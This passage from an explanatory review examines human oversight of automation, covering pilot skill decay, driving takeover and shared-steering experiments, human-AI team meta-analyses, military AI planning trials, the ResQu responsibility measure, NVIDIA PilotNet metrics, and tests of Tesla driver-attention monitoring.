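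The pilots did worse at keeping track of the flight. Without the computer that normally handles navigation, all but one made a significant error during the arrival, approach or climb. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the permitted minimum altitude. Nearly all the pilots could still operate the old radio navigation equipment, but they had trouble checking the chart, working out where they were and deciding what to do next.

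Casner and colleagues then created silent failures in the cockpit by giving the pilots faulty instruments and secretly disabling the warnings.

| Faulty reading | Pilots who said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Strayed from the assigned path or triggered the stall warning | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Heading | 15 of 16 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
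| Airspeed | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Almost all the pilots noticed the faults, but they had difficulty understanding them and acting on them. The airspeed fault was especially hard because every airspeed reading in the cockpit was wrong. Half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling failures at their airline did no better on any of the three.

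The pilots' physical skills lasted surprisingly well, but their skill at the thinking that automation had taken over did not. Bainbridge had expected physical skills to fade along with knowledge, so these results support her only in part. An earlier study of pilots who stopped flying for four months had found the same pattern. Pilots whose airlines have them fly by hand occasionally may therefore be practising the skills that least need practice.

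Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so their experiment cannot prove that automation caused the weaknesses. All 16 pilots said they had trained thoroughly in the old navigation methods, which makes forgetting the most likely explanation. The researchers also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = .56) and set off more stall warnings (r = .76). Pilots may keep these skills by following what the computer is doing, but this is only a correlation among 16 people, and weaker pilots may simply daydream more.

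### A silent failure in every drive

George and colleagues used silent failures to study what drivers feel as well as what they do. Their 24 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and held a force-feedback steering wheel. The car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h on a two-lane rural road and had to overtake slower vehicles by moving into the path of oncoming traffic. Each participant drove once manually and then eight times with automation. Four of the automated drives used shared steering, in which the driver and computer steered together throughout, and four used traded steering, in which a light twist of the wheel gave the driver full authority.

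In every automated drive, the car at some point steered towards a motorcyclist and would have hit them if the driver did nothing. The motorcyclist's position varied so that drivers could not learn where to expect the danger. After each automated drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10: that they had enough control, that the car understood their intentions, that they understood the car, that they and the car were working together, that they felt responsible, that they felt safe, and that they trusted the car. The first five came from the properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues had proposed for meaningful human control.

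George and colleagues found that the minimum time to collision, meaning how close in time the car and motorcyclist came to crashing, was longer with shared steering (p = .03). They do not report how many drivers hit the motorcyclist. Drivers with shared steering also reacted sooner, intervened more often and used less peak force (p < .001 for each). Shared steering made no significant difference to how smoothly the car travelled or how much the driver and computer steered against each other.

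Part of the apparent advantage, including the faster reactions, may come from how the researchers defined their measures. With shared steering, they stopped the clock when the driver's force began to oppose the computer's, but with traded steering they stopped it when authority changed. They also counted interventions differently in the two versions. Time to collision does not have this problem, but its result is the weakest of the four, and George and colleagues had tested eight such differences.

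The researchers also predicted 15 links between what drivers did and how they rated the drive, and confirmed one. The more the driver and car steered against each other, the less the driver felt understood by the car (slope −0.34, p = .001). This result would remain significant after a strict correction for 15 tests. Drivers' written comments also support it, since several complained of steering forces that opposed what they wanted to do.

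But the car's software followed a prerecorded path and never adapted to the driver. A manufacturer could therefore make drivers feel understood just by making the steering lighter, without making the car respond any better to their reasons. The tracking condition requires the car to respond to those reasons.

The experiment has several limits:

- The participants were all fairly young and came from around one university.
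- Each drive lasted about 103 seconds, so nobody had time to become bored or complacent.
- Drivers had no brake or accelerator, although braking would be an obvious response to a motorcyclist in the way.
- The researchers had told them to expect failures that could cause collisions, and every automated drive then contained one.

The short drives and the instructions probably made people more alert than they would be on an ordinary commute, but the missing brake made their task harder. The two automated versions were also deliberately simple and gave no warnings. So the results are more useful for showing how to study control than for predicting what drivers will do in a commercial car, and George and colleagues present them that way.

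### Feeling in control

Contrary to the prediction, drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure tended to say they had more control (slope 0.24, p = .014). This finding is tentative because it would not remain significant after the same correction for 15 tests.

George and colleagues consider the possibility that people who felt in control became complacent and reacted late. They doubt this because shared steering produced both higher ratings of control and faster reactions. However, their analysis had already accounted for the type of steering, so complacency could still explain differences between drives with the same type. They also suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which makes the driver feel more influential.

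A driver's rating of control measures how much control the driver felt, whereas actual control depends on whether the driver could have changed the outcome, given the time, the road and the state of the car. Drivers may feel in command for an hour on the motorway because they have not had to intervene, and then have one second for a takeover that usually takes two or three. Conversely, a car that resists every small correction may feel uncontrollable but give way easily when the driver pushes hard.

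Ratings of responsibility were fairly high with both types of steering. George and colleagues suggest that telling people about their duty was enough to make them accept it, even where the system limited their ability to fulfil it. This is some evidence that drivers can recognise their own responsibility, which is part of the tracing condition, but not that they could do what the duty required. A court that relied on a driver's sense of responsibility could therefore blame someone who never had a real chance to prevent the crash.

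Lucas Suryana, one of the study's two lead authors, based a chapter of his dissertation on an earlier version of the paper, then titled "The Illusion of Control?". Suryana (2026), *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, calls relying mainly on drivers' constant vigilance "structurally fragile". He also proposes that the only way to keep operators feeling responsible is to make sure they always see the situation as potentially hazardous. That would be exhausting on a long drive, and it would not give them more time to avoid the motorcyclist.

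## Experiments on human-machine teams and a measure of responsibility

Takeover experiments measure whether a person can take over when a machine fails, but they leave out cases where an operator interferes with a machine that was right. In Skitka's flight task, the students who supervised the aid were right about as often as the aid alone, so on balance they added almost nothing to its accuracy. Such an operator may hold the job and the legal duty, but is only nominally responsible for the outcome.

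To find out what operators add, researchers have to test the person alone, the machine alone and the two together.

### Does the pair beat its better member?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported results for humans alone, AI alone and the two together. The averages below are in Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. A g of 0.5 means the human-AI pair did better than its comparison by half a standard deviation.

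| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, for choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 (not significant) |

AI usually helped people, but a person and an AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Researchers ran the same experiment on several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the pair 69%. In identifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the pair 90%.

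In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine, while people who are bad at it overrule good advice and accept bad advice. They didn't test this, but it fits both examples. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its advice made no significant difference.

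This is a problem for the usual practice of keeping a person in charge by giving them the final say. Companies and armies tend to automate a decision once the machine is better at it, which is when a person with the final say is most likely to make the results worse. Giving the person and the machine the parts each does best might work better, but only three of the experiments divided the task in advance, and their average gain was not significant (g = 0.22).

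This evidence alone is a weak basis for removing the operator, because the results varied greatly between experiments and an organisation does not always know beforehand whether the human or the machine is better. Average accuracy can also be the wrong goal. A missile operator who wrongly cancels five launches at enemy aircraft and stops one at an airliner has made the team less accurate, but most of us would want that operator there.

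### When a machine joins the crew

*Human–Autonomy Teaming* (O'Neill, McNeese and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 76 articles on partnerships closer than a person receiving advice from a machine. In these partnerships, people and machines must depend on each other's work, pursue a common goal and have distinct roles, and the people must recognise the machine as a member of the team. The review also required at least level 5 on the ten-step scale of automation, where the computer proposes an action and carries it out if a person approves. A missile computer that only recommends a target, at level 4, is therefore a tool, whereas one that fires unless the crew objects, at level 6, could be a teammate.

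All 76 articles reported simulations, since no field study met the criteria. Fifty-seven used military or emergency tasks. The most common set-up, found in 18 articles, was a simulated drone with a crew of three. The navigator tells the pilot about the next target, the pilot and the photographer work out a suitable height and speed, and the photographer reports whether the picture is good enough. In some studies, the "machine" was secretly a person typing or speaking.

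All-human teams almost always did better than teams with a machine member. This may be partly because people offered updates before their teammates needed them, while in teams with a machine, more of the messages were repeated requests. Teams did better when they had practiced with the machine and when it was more reliable, and people coped better with an unreliable machine when they knew about its weaknesses. Information about the machine's reasoning often improved performance and trust, but it could add to people's workload or make them complacent.

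Giving the machine more autonomy generally improved results too. However, in 11 of the 15 studies that varied autonomy, a more autonomous machine did more of the work, which would explain why people found the job easier. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 studies from 2015 to 2025 in *From testbeds to high-stakes work* and described the evidence on human-AI teams as still scattered across fields and research traditions.

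Comparing a mixed crew with an all-human one can help someone decide whether to replace a crew member, but it does not show what the remaining people contribute. *When robots reshape teams*, a 2026 search-and-rescue experiment, reports such a comparison. Mission commanders trusted their navigator less when the navigator's side included a robot (p = .01). Teams found an average of 4.21 victims with the robot and 4.72 without it, a difference that was not significant (p = .18). This is weak evidence that the robot did no harm, because the result is compatible with a loss of about one victim per mission.

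### Pilots, planners and uncrewed aircraft

Air forces want fighter pilots to direct uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside them. In an exercise in Florida, the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two uncrewed XQ-58A Valkyries (Hodges, 2025, *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms*). The exercise showed that a pilot can control two drones while flying a third aircraft, but nobody flew the same mission without the pilots or without the drones for comparison.

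*Cognitive reinforcement for aircrew coordination with autonomous collaborative platforms in next-generation fighters* describes a controlled experiment with 40 military aircrew in virtual reality. Uncrewed wingmen proposed targets, and the aircrew judged whether each was valid. Everyone took the test twice, 24 hours apart, and one group also spent 45 minutes practising these judgements on a computer. The practice significantly reduced errors and response times. Both groups felt a similar drop in workload, so perceived workload was a poor guide to who had improved.

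If Vaccaro and colleagues are right that people contribute most when they are good at the task themselves, this kind of training could make an operator's approval more useful. The experiment did not test whether the trained aircrew chose targets better than the drones would have alone.

Other aviation studies have focused on trust. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes a simulator experiment that tested whether distrust of one machine spreads to others among 13 experienced fighter pilots. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined how trust changed during real autonomous flights in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*. Trust affects whether pilots will use a machine, but a pilot who trusts a drone completely may still contribute nothing to its decisions.

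The US Air Force came closer to the right comparison in September 2025, in an experiment called DASH 3. Software teams and military staff from the United States, Canada and Britain planned responses to simulated problems, such as rerouting aircraft after an attack on their base. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's own account, reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48% of the plans made by people working without the tools. The AI tools produced plans in under a minute, while people without them took about 19 minutes.

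These figures compare the best machine with people working without it, and do not include people using it. They also favour the machine, because the Air Force picked the best of several tools but not the best of the human planners. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, said in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (Breaking Defense, 2026) that the organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training and wanted the participants under stress. The company that made the best tool had also reorganised the briefing material so that its software could read it.

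One participant described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a starting point. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that tools in the DASH series could propose bad or nonsensical options, which people had to catch. A full comparison would count the bad plans that people caught and the good plans that they rejected. People whose own plans work only half the time may not be good at finding the three bad plans in every hundred that the AI produces.

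In a follow-up in May 2026, an Air Force captain said his team completed five or six taskings in the time one had taken before. Analysis was still under way when DefenseScoop published *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026). His account is about speed, which would also increase if a crew approved everything without reading it.

### A score for the operator's share

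In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, proposed a way to measure an operator's causal responsibility, or how much the operator contributes to an outcome. They assume that meaningful human control requires at least some causal responsibility. The score depends on how well someone who knew what the machine had done could predict the outcome. The operator scores 0 if that person could predict it perfectly, and 1, or 100%, if knowing what the machine had done did not help at all.

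The measure of unpredictability is Shannon's entropy, in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible result. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain result has 0. Let Y be the machine's recommendation and X the operator's choice. When the operator has the final word, X is also the outcome, and the formula is:

Responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

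H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains about the operator's choice once we know the recommendation, and H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about the two together. The score is the fraction of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know the machine's part.

Suppose a missile crew's aid outputs "fire" and "hold" equally often. An operator who always follows its advice fires half the time, so H(X) is 1 bit. The advice fully determines the operator's choice, so H(X|Y) is 0 and the responsibility score is 0.

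A second operator overrides the aid 10% of the time in each direction. She also fires half the time, so H(X) is still 1 bit. But after either recommendation there is a 90% chance that she obeys and a 10% chance that she does not:

H(X|Y) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits

Her score is 0.469 / 1, or about 47%, although she changed only one decision in ten. The score measures neither the share of decisions she changed nor her share of the blame.

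Douer and Meyer used the formula to predict how much a rational operator would contribute to a weapon's decisions. They assumed that the operator has some independent information about each target and knows how good the machine is. They described the operator and the machine by their sensitivity, meaning how well each can tell targets from other objects. When the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, the operator's score falls below 20%, and at three times it is close to 0. Even with a far better machine, the operator contributes much more if the machine's designers had a very different view from the operator of how serious different errors are, because a rational operator would then rely on the machine less.

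On these assumptions, a weapon that waits for approval and one that fires unless the operator objects get the same score, because a rational operator would make the same choices with both. But the model does not include time, so it does not capture how differently the two weapons behave when a distracted crew does nothing.

### Random overriding

The formula does not account for whether the operator was right. Suppose the missile crew's aid makes 100 recommendations and 10 are wrong, five to "fire" and five to "hold".

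| What the operator does | Correct decisions in 100, on average | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 90 | 0% |
| Overrides exactly the ten wrong recommendations | 100 | 47% |
| Overrides 10% of recommendations at random | 82 | 47% |
| Ignores the aid and tosses a coin | 50 | 100% |
| Always does the opposite | 10 | 0% |

An operator who corrects every mistake gets the same responsibility score as one who overrides the machine at random, and an operator who decides by tossing a coin gets the highest possible score. Douer and Meyer's predictions avoid this problem because they assume a rational operator, who would not act at random. But anyone who applies the formula to real operators needs a second measure, such as whether the operators' decisions were better than the machine's.

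A low score can also mislead. If a machine makes one mistake in 1,000 recommendations, with mistakes split evenly between the two possible recommendations, an operator who catches every mistake scores only about 1%. She may have excellent control, because she would have stepped in whenever she had reason to. The formula measures how much operators usually change, while the tracking condition concerns what would happen if the relevant reasons were different.

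The score is also an average over many decisions, so a court could not use it to divide the blame for a single launch. It assumes that the people and the machine behave stably over time, which is doubtful for an operator who is learning or tiring. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), a further demonstration of the measure, leaves more complex machines and kinds of interaction to future work.

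### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the predictions on 60 students who played factory inspectors. Each student saw a rectangle on a screen and decided from its length whether an item was defective. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green light showed an automated aid's conclusion. (The formula in the paper misprints H(Y) as H(X) in the numerator.)

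Half the students had an easy version of the task and half had a hard one, with more overlap. Every student worked with both a weak aid, which was right 69% of the time, and a strong one, which was right 87%. A student who used the lengths as well as possible would have matched the weak aid's accuracy in the hard version and the strong aid's in the easy one.

| Task | Aid | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility |
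|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | Strong | 47% | 60% |

Students with the hard task and the strong aid contributed almost four times as much as predicted, and this made their results worse. The combined sensitivity of student and aid was 2.0, while the aid's alone was 2.3, so the students would have done better by obeying the light. The flaw in the formula appears in these data, because the students earned a higher score partly by overruling good advice. Douer and Meyer think the students overestimated their own ability.

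That is the opposite of automation bias. The tasks may explain the difference. These students had nothing else to do, could always see the rectangle and learned after every choice whether they had been right, while Skitka's students were busy with a joystick.

A second experiment, with 30 students, used only the hard task. With the same strong aid as before, measured responsibility was 43%, again far above the predicted 12%. Another version of the aid was set to miss almost no defects, so it gave many false alarms. The students relied on it much less, and their measured responsibility was 85%, against a predicted 73%.

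The model is good at ranking designs by how much people will contribute, but less good at predicting the amount. Across the six conditions in the two experiments, predicted and measured responsibility had a correlation of .98, but a correlation can be nearly perfect even when the predictions are consistently too extreme. In a straight-line fit to the six averages, the students' measured responsibility rose only about 6 points for each 10-point rise in the prediction.

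The students also rated how much they had used each aid and how much it had contributed. The average ratings correlated closely with measured responsibility (r = .94 across the six conditions), although they depended more on how good the students thought the aid was than on how much the students had actually contributed.

Those questions were about reliance. Only one used the word "responsible", asking whether a person helped by this system "remains responsible for the classification process". In the first experiment, students with the hard task and the strong aid rated their own contribution 2.5 out of 7 on average, but rated this statement 4.3. Douer and Meyer rescaled the two sets of answers and concluded that people judge others much as they judge themselves. But the questions were different, and the students may have meant that an inspector still has a duty to get the answer right even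 when the aid does most of the classifying.

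## Road tests, field measurements and interviews with drivers

Douer and Meyer's students learned at once whether each decision had been right, but a driver who supervises a car on a real road may go for hours with nothing to correct. The evidence about that job comes from engineers who count how often a human has to step in, independent testers who measure when cars warn their drivers and film what the drivers do, and interviewers who ask owners how they use their cars.

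### A network that learned to steer

In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) at the chip company NVIDIA trained a neural network to steer using examples of human steering. The paper is relevant here because the team judged its car by how seldom a human had to intervene. It is purely an engineering paper, with no theory of responsibility and no study of the person in the driver's seat.

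Engineers had usually divided the job among separate programs, one to find the lane markings, another to plan a path and a third to turn the wheel. In "end-to-end" driving, a single network does all of this. Camera images go in and a steering command comes out, and nobody tells the network what a lane marking is. The team trained it in four steps:

1. **Recording.** People drove in New Jersey and several other states, by day and night and in sun, fog, rain and snow. Three cameras behind the windscreen filmed the road while a computer recorded the steering. By late March 2016 the team had about 72 hours of driving.
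2. **Selecting.** The team kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in one lane, and included extra curves so that the network would not simply learn to go straight.
3. **Adding mistakes.** Drivers who stay in their lane provide few examples of how to recover from an error. The team used the side cameras and altered images to show the car off-centre or pointing the wrong way, and paired each image with the steering that would bring it back within two seconds.
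4. **Training.** The network proposed a steering command for each image, and the computer adjusted the network's 250,000 or so parameters to bring the proposal closer to the desired command.

The network's training data contained only the pictures and the steering, so if a driver eased away from a parked van in case someone opened its door, the data did not include that reason.

The team tested the network in simulation before trying it on the road. The simulator altered recorded video to show roughly what the camera would have seen if the network had been steering, on test routes that added up to about 100 miles and three hours. Whenever the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the centre of its lane, the simulator counted one human intervention and put the car back. The team assumed that a real intervention would take six seconds, enough for a person to take control, re-centre the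 car and switch the self-steering on again. That gave a formula for what they called autonomy:

autonomy = (1 − (number of interventions × 6 seconds) / elapsed time in seconds) × 100

In their example, 10 interventions in 600 seconds take up 60 seconds, so the autonomy is 90%.

On the road, the team measured the share of time the car steered itself, excluding lane changes and turns from one road into another. The figure was about 98% on a typical drive from their office in Holmdel to the nearby town of Atlantic Highlands. They also drove 10 miles on the Garden State Parkway, a divided motorway, without intervening.

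### What 98% leaves out

If a car steers itself for 98% of an hour, a person steers for the other 72 seconds. That could mean 12 interventions of six seconds each (one every five minutes) or a single intervention of 72 seconds. The driver's job would be very different in each case, but the percentage is the same. The formula also counts six seconds for every intervention, whether the car was drifting on an empty road or heading for a lorry.

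Neither measure shows whether the driver was fit to intervene. Six seconds may be enough for someone watching the road with hands near the wheel, but some drivers in the takeover experiments took longer than that just to begin braking or steering. NVIDIA's test cars had a safety driver whose whole job was to stay alert, unlike most ordinary drivers.

The simulator counts every drift of more than a metre, but the road test counts a drift only if the driver notices it and takes the wheel. The road score therefore improves when the driver neglects this job. If the driver slept through the hour and happened not to crash, the car would score 100%.

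The results also exclude lane changes and junctions, which are among the harder parts of driving. The network only steered, and in the early road tests the car's ordinary cruise control handled its speed. The Parkway run without intervention was too short to prove much. A car that needed help once every 3.3 miles on average would still have about a 5% chance of covering 10 miles without any.

Bojarski and colleagues presented their results as preliminary and wanted better ways to verify the network's robustness. Others described their autonomy measure more loosely. *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2019) defines autonomy as the percentage of time the network drives the car, which readers could easily mistake for a measurement on real roads. The formula estimates that percentage from simulated drifts.

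### Five hundred kilometres per takeover

NVIDIA kept developing the system under the name PilotNet. In *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) reported that the best version, using one forward-facing camera and no radar, laser sensors or maps, could steer for about 500 km on highways before a human had to take over. An early version had managed about 10 km. A person intervened once on the highway during a trip of about 1,300 km from New Jersey to North Carolina and back, which included some heavy rain and night driving.

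Distance per takeover is a better measure than a percentage of time because it distinguishes twelve short interventions from one long one. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* counts only takeovers needed to avoid a dangerous situation. It also leaves out places where highways split or merge, so the figure applies to the simplest kind of road.

At 100 km/h, the early version needed help about every six minutes. The 2020 version needed it about once every five hours, which is ten times Bainbridge's half-hour limit for effective watching. Someone who drove for an hour each working day would have to prevent one dangerous situation a week, without knowing which day it would happen.

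A car that needs fewer takeovers can be safer even if its driver becomes much worse at taking over. Suppose an ordinary driver misses 1% of the necessary takeovers in an early version of the car and 25% in a later one. If the early version needs 10,000 takeovers over 100,000 km, the driver misses 100. If the later version needs 200 over the same distance, the driver misses 50. Dangerous misses fall by half, but each one is weaker evidence of carelessness, because an ordinary driver misses one in four. A court that sees only the crash could easily blame a driver of the later version as much as a driver of the early one.

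The PilotNet team also found that a system can score better in simulation while it drives worse on the road. In mid-2019 the distance between failures kept rising in simulation, but the real car became less stable. The engineers discovered the problem only because they were also testing on the road. They got a clue when networks trained only to stay in their lane performed perfect lane changes in the simulator. The simulator worked by distorting real video, and the networks had learned to use the distortions to follow the path of the human who recorded it, including any lane changes. The team largely solved the problem by training on lane centres that people had marked by hand.

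Small changes in the surroundings could also affect the car's driving. Before a public demonstration in Las Vegas in 2017, the team trained the car on the course in the rain. Its driving got worse when the sun came out, and after the organisers moved some fences and banners, it failed to stay in its lane. The team had to retrain it on the spot.

Engineers can partly check what such a network relies on. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network … Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to highlight the parts of an image that most affect the steering. These included lane markings, parked cars and the grass at the edge of an unmarked road. When the researchers shifted only the highlighted parts sideways, the steering changed nearly as much as when they shifted the whole image, which is good evidence that the method finds the parts the network relies on. The method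 doesn't explain why the network steers by a particular amount.

In 2020 the PilotNet team concluded that high performance "inevitably comes at the price of fine-grained explainability". They based this on their own experience and on developments in the field, not on a comparison of systems that differed only in explainability. If they are right, the tracing condition is harder to meet but not impossible, since an engineer could know that a network fails in low sun without being able to explain how. The trouble in 2019 is more worrying because for a while the engineers did not know even that.

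End-to-end driving has since reached ordinary buyers. In early 2024 a network trained on video replaced much of the hand-written code that Tesla's Full Self-Driving used on city streets. NVIDIA and the British company Wayve develop similar software for carmakers. These newer systems control speed as well as steering and can drive through junctions. In 2026 the version of Full Self-Driving that Tesla sells to owners is still a level 2 feature with "Supervised" in its name. The network does nearly all the driving, but the owner must watch it and is responsible for the rest of the driving.

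### Testing the warnings

If drivers cannot keep watch for hours unaided, the car has to detect when they stop. Mary Cummings, who ran the missile experiment, later tested how well cars do this. For *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions*, Bauchwitz and Cummings (2020) borrowed three 2018 Teslas through a car-sharing service. The same driver tested all three on a motorway and a closed track, and on the track he pretended to be distracted.

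| Test | What the car was supposed to do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway at 70 mph, hands off the wheel until an alert | Ask for hands about every 25 seconds, according to Tesla | It asked about every 32 seconds |
| Mock roadworks at 25 mph, with Autopilot steering | Alert the driver and avoid the cones | No alert in 14 of 30 trials, and one car failed to avoid the cones in all ten of its trials |
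| Drifting out of the lane at 35 mph, with only cruise control on | Alert the driver and steer back | Neither in 14 of 28 trials |
| Sharp curves without lane markings, with the driver ignoring all alerts | Alert the driver, then stop | It stopped safely in all 30 trials, but in ten the first alert came only after about 380 metres |

The mock roadworks resembled those in the earlier example of the motorcyclist. Tesla did not design Autopilot for roadworks, and a driver is supposed to know this and switch it off. The car that kept heading for the cones gave an alert in three of its ten trials, so a driver who had looked away in the other seven would have had no warning from the car.

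That car was also erratic on the motorway, where it weaved in its lane and hit the rumble strips. The three cars were the same model and year, but they did not all have the same software. The erratic one also had a different computer and had received an update the evening before, so Bauchwitz and Cummings cannot say why the cars behaved differently. Ten runs in each of three cars are also too few to estimate how often Model 3s in general fail to warn. The result still casts doubt on whether drivers can learn the limits of their car through experience, because those limits may change overnight or differ in a borrowed car of the same model.

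Cummings, Bauchwitz and Kang (2022), in *ADAS Vision Risk Assessment*, repeated the motorway test with six cars from 2021, three each of two models they call A and B. Model B prompted drivers to put their hands on the wheel every 34 seconds, with little variation. Model A's prompts came 52 seconds apart on average, but the interval ranged from 16 seconds to more than two minutes. In eight of Model A's 120 runs, the driver covered the whole 4.5-mile route hands-free without any prompt.

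Almost all the reminders were silent icons, with 867 standard icons and only seven that came with a sound. Distracted drivers need the reminders most, but they may well be looking elsewhere and miss an icon. Cummings and Bauchwitz (2023), in *Driver Alerting in ADAS-Equipped Cars*, judged the use of sound together with images "very inadequate".

The researchers designed the motorway test to find out whether low sun affects the reminders. They concluded that it did for Model B, but the evidence is weak. Model B gave 317 reminders with the sun low and 292 with it high. More reminders came with the sun in the camera's view when it was low than when it was high, but that may be only because a low sun is in view more of the time.

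In another test, an inflatable dummy in a shirt and jeans crossed a track in front of cars travelling at 40 mph. Model A did not detect it, warn the driver or brake in any of 120 trials. Model B showed a pedestrian on its screen in 122 of 123 trials and braked in 103. It accelerated in three trials, one with each of the three Model B cars, all on clearly marked lanes, where the researchers would have expected the best performance. In 63% of Model B's trials, the pedestrian icon was the driver's only alert.

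The dummy moved just fast enough to clear the car's path even if the car did not brake, and no car hit it. A car that predicted this correctly would have had little reason to brake, so not every trial without braking was an error. A car's sensors may also register an inflatable figure differently from a person. Neither point justifies accelerating, and a driver relying on Model A would have had to see the dummy without the car's help.

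Many of these systems monitor a driver's attention by measuring force on the steering wheel, while others use a camera pointed at the driver's face. AAA (2022), the American motorists' association, compared the two methods using two cars of each type. In the first condition, drivers took their hands off the wheel and looked down while keeping their heads up. In the second, they took their hands off the wheel and turned their heads towards the centre console. In the third, they tried to defeat the system by varying their gaze and occasionally touching the wheel. A steering sensor cannot distinguish the first two conditions from a driver who is watching the road with no hands on the wheel. A camera that tracks only the head could fail to detect that a driver in the first condition is looking down.

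### A month with Autopilot

Track tests show what a car does when a researcher acts as a distracted driver. Naturalistic studies use in-car cameras to record people on their normal journeys. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2019) analyzed two such studies, comparing drivers using assistance with drivers under normal conditions. Cummings and colleagues cite the analysis as evidence that distraction and inattention increase with these systems.

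*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed drivers as they got used to a level 2 system, Tesla's Autopilot. Researchers from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave 14 drivers who had never used a level 2 system about an hour and a half of training, then lent each of them a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Autopilot in these cars inferred attention only from force on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it showed a grey icon and a flashing blue light. If the driver did not respond, it added beeps, then slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

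The drivers covered 12,161 miles on Autopilot and received 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles. Their habits changed over the month:

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that stopped at the silent icon, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated further, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Drivers' hands already on the wheel when the reminder began | 80% | 43% |

Drivers also spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things in the seconds around a reminder. Mueller and colleagues interpret this as drivers learning from the sequence how long they could ignore the road before the car did anything unpleasant, and using the silent icon as their cue to touch the wheel. The reminders led drivers to respond sooner and rarely let them escalate, but this was partly because drivers got better at managing the reminders.

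The steering sensor was a poor guide to attention in both directions. Where the video showed the driver's hands, at least one was already on the wheel at the start of 52% of the reminders that stopped at the icon. Many drivers were therefore getting reminders to do something they were already doing. Drivers also ended 126 reminders by moving the wheel with another part of the body, such as a knee. A driver can also hold the wheel without watching the road, or the reverse.

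Sixteen reminders ended in a lockout, but one driver accounted for 12 of them, so the study cannot show how lockouts affect drivers generally. The sample was small and mostly male. The researchers analysed only the ten seconds before and after each reminder, and in about a third of cases they could not see where the driver was looking. They cannot say how attentive these drivers were during the long stretches between reminders, or whether they would have looked away less without Autopilot. The study does show that people may adapt within weeks to a safeguard that a test would measure only once.

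### Ratings and crash reports

Alexandra Mueller, the study's lead author, told reporters that escalating reminders were very effective at changing what drivers do, but that better safeguards were needed to make drivers more attentive. CarExpert's *Study shows how new car safety tech is driving people to distraction* reports that Tesla had already added warnings to Autopilot through a recall. The US regulator later found that drivers had to opt in to some of the changes and could reverse them.

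The IIHS now rates these safeguards. It checks whether a system monitors the driver's eyes and hands, how soon and in how many ways it gives reminders, and what it does if the driver fails to respond. In its first ratings, published in March 2024, 11 of the 14 systems were "poor", including Autopilot. One was "acceptable" and none was "good". The ratings give manufacturers a reason to install better monitoring, which they might otherwise avoid because it annoys customers. But the institute based the ratings on the systems' design rather than on crash data, and drivers could still learn to do only the minimum needed to satisfy a highly rated system's reminders.

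Crash reports are a more direct measure of safety. Since 2021 the regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report certain crashes in which a level 2 system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. Its first summary, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes over about ten months, 273 of them in Teslas. NHTSA warned against using the figures to compare manufacturers. They do not include the miles driven with each system, so a company with many cars in heavy use can report more crashes even if its system is safer. Tesla also receives crash data automatically from its cars, while some other companies may learn of a crash only when a customer complains. NHTSA narrowed its reporting rules in 2025, so a later fall in reports would not necessarily mean fewer crashes.

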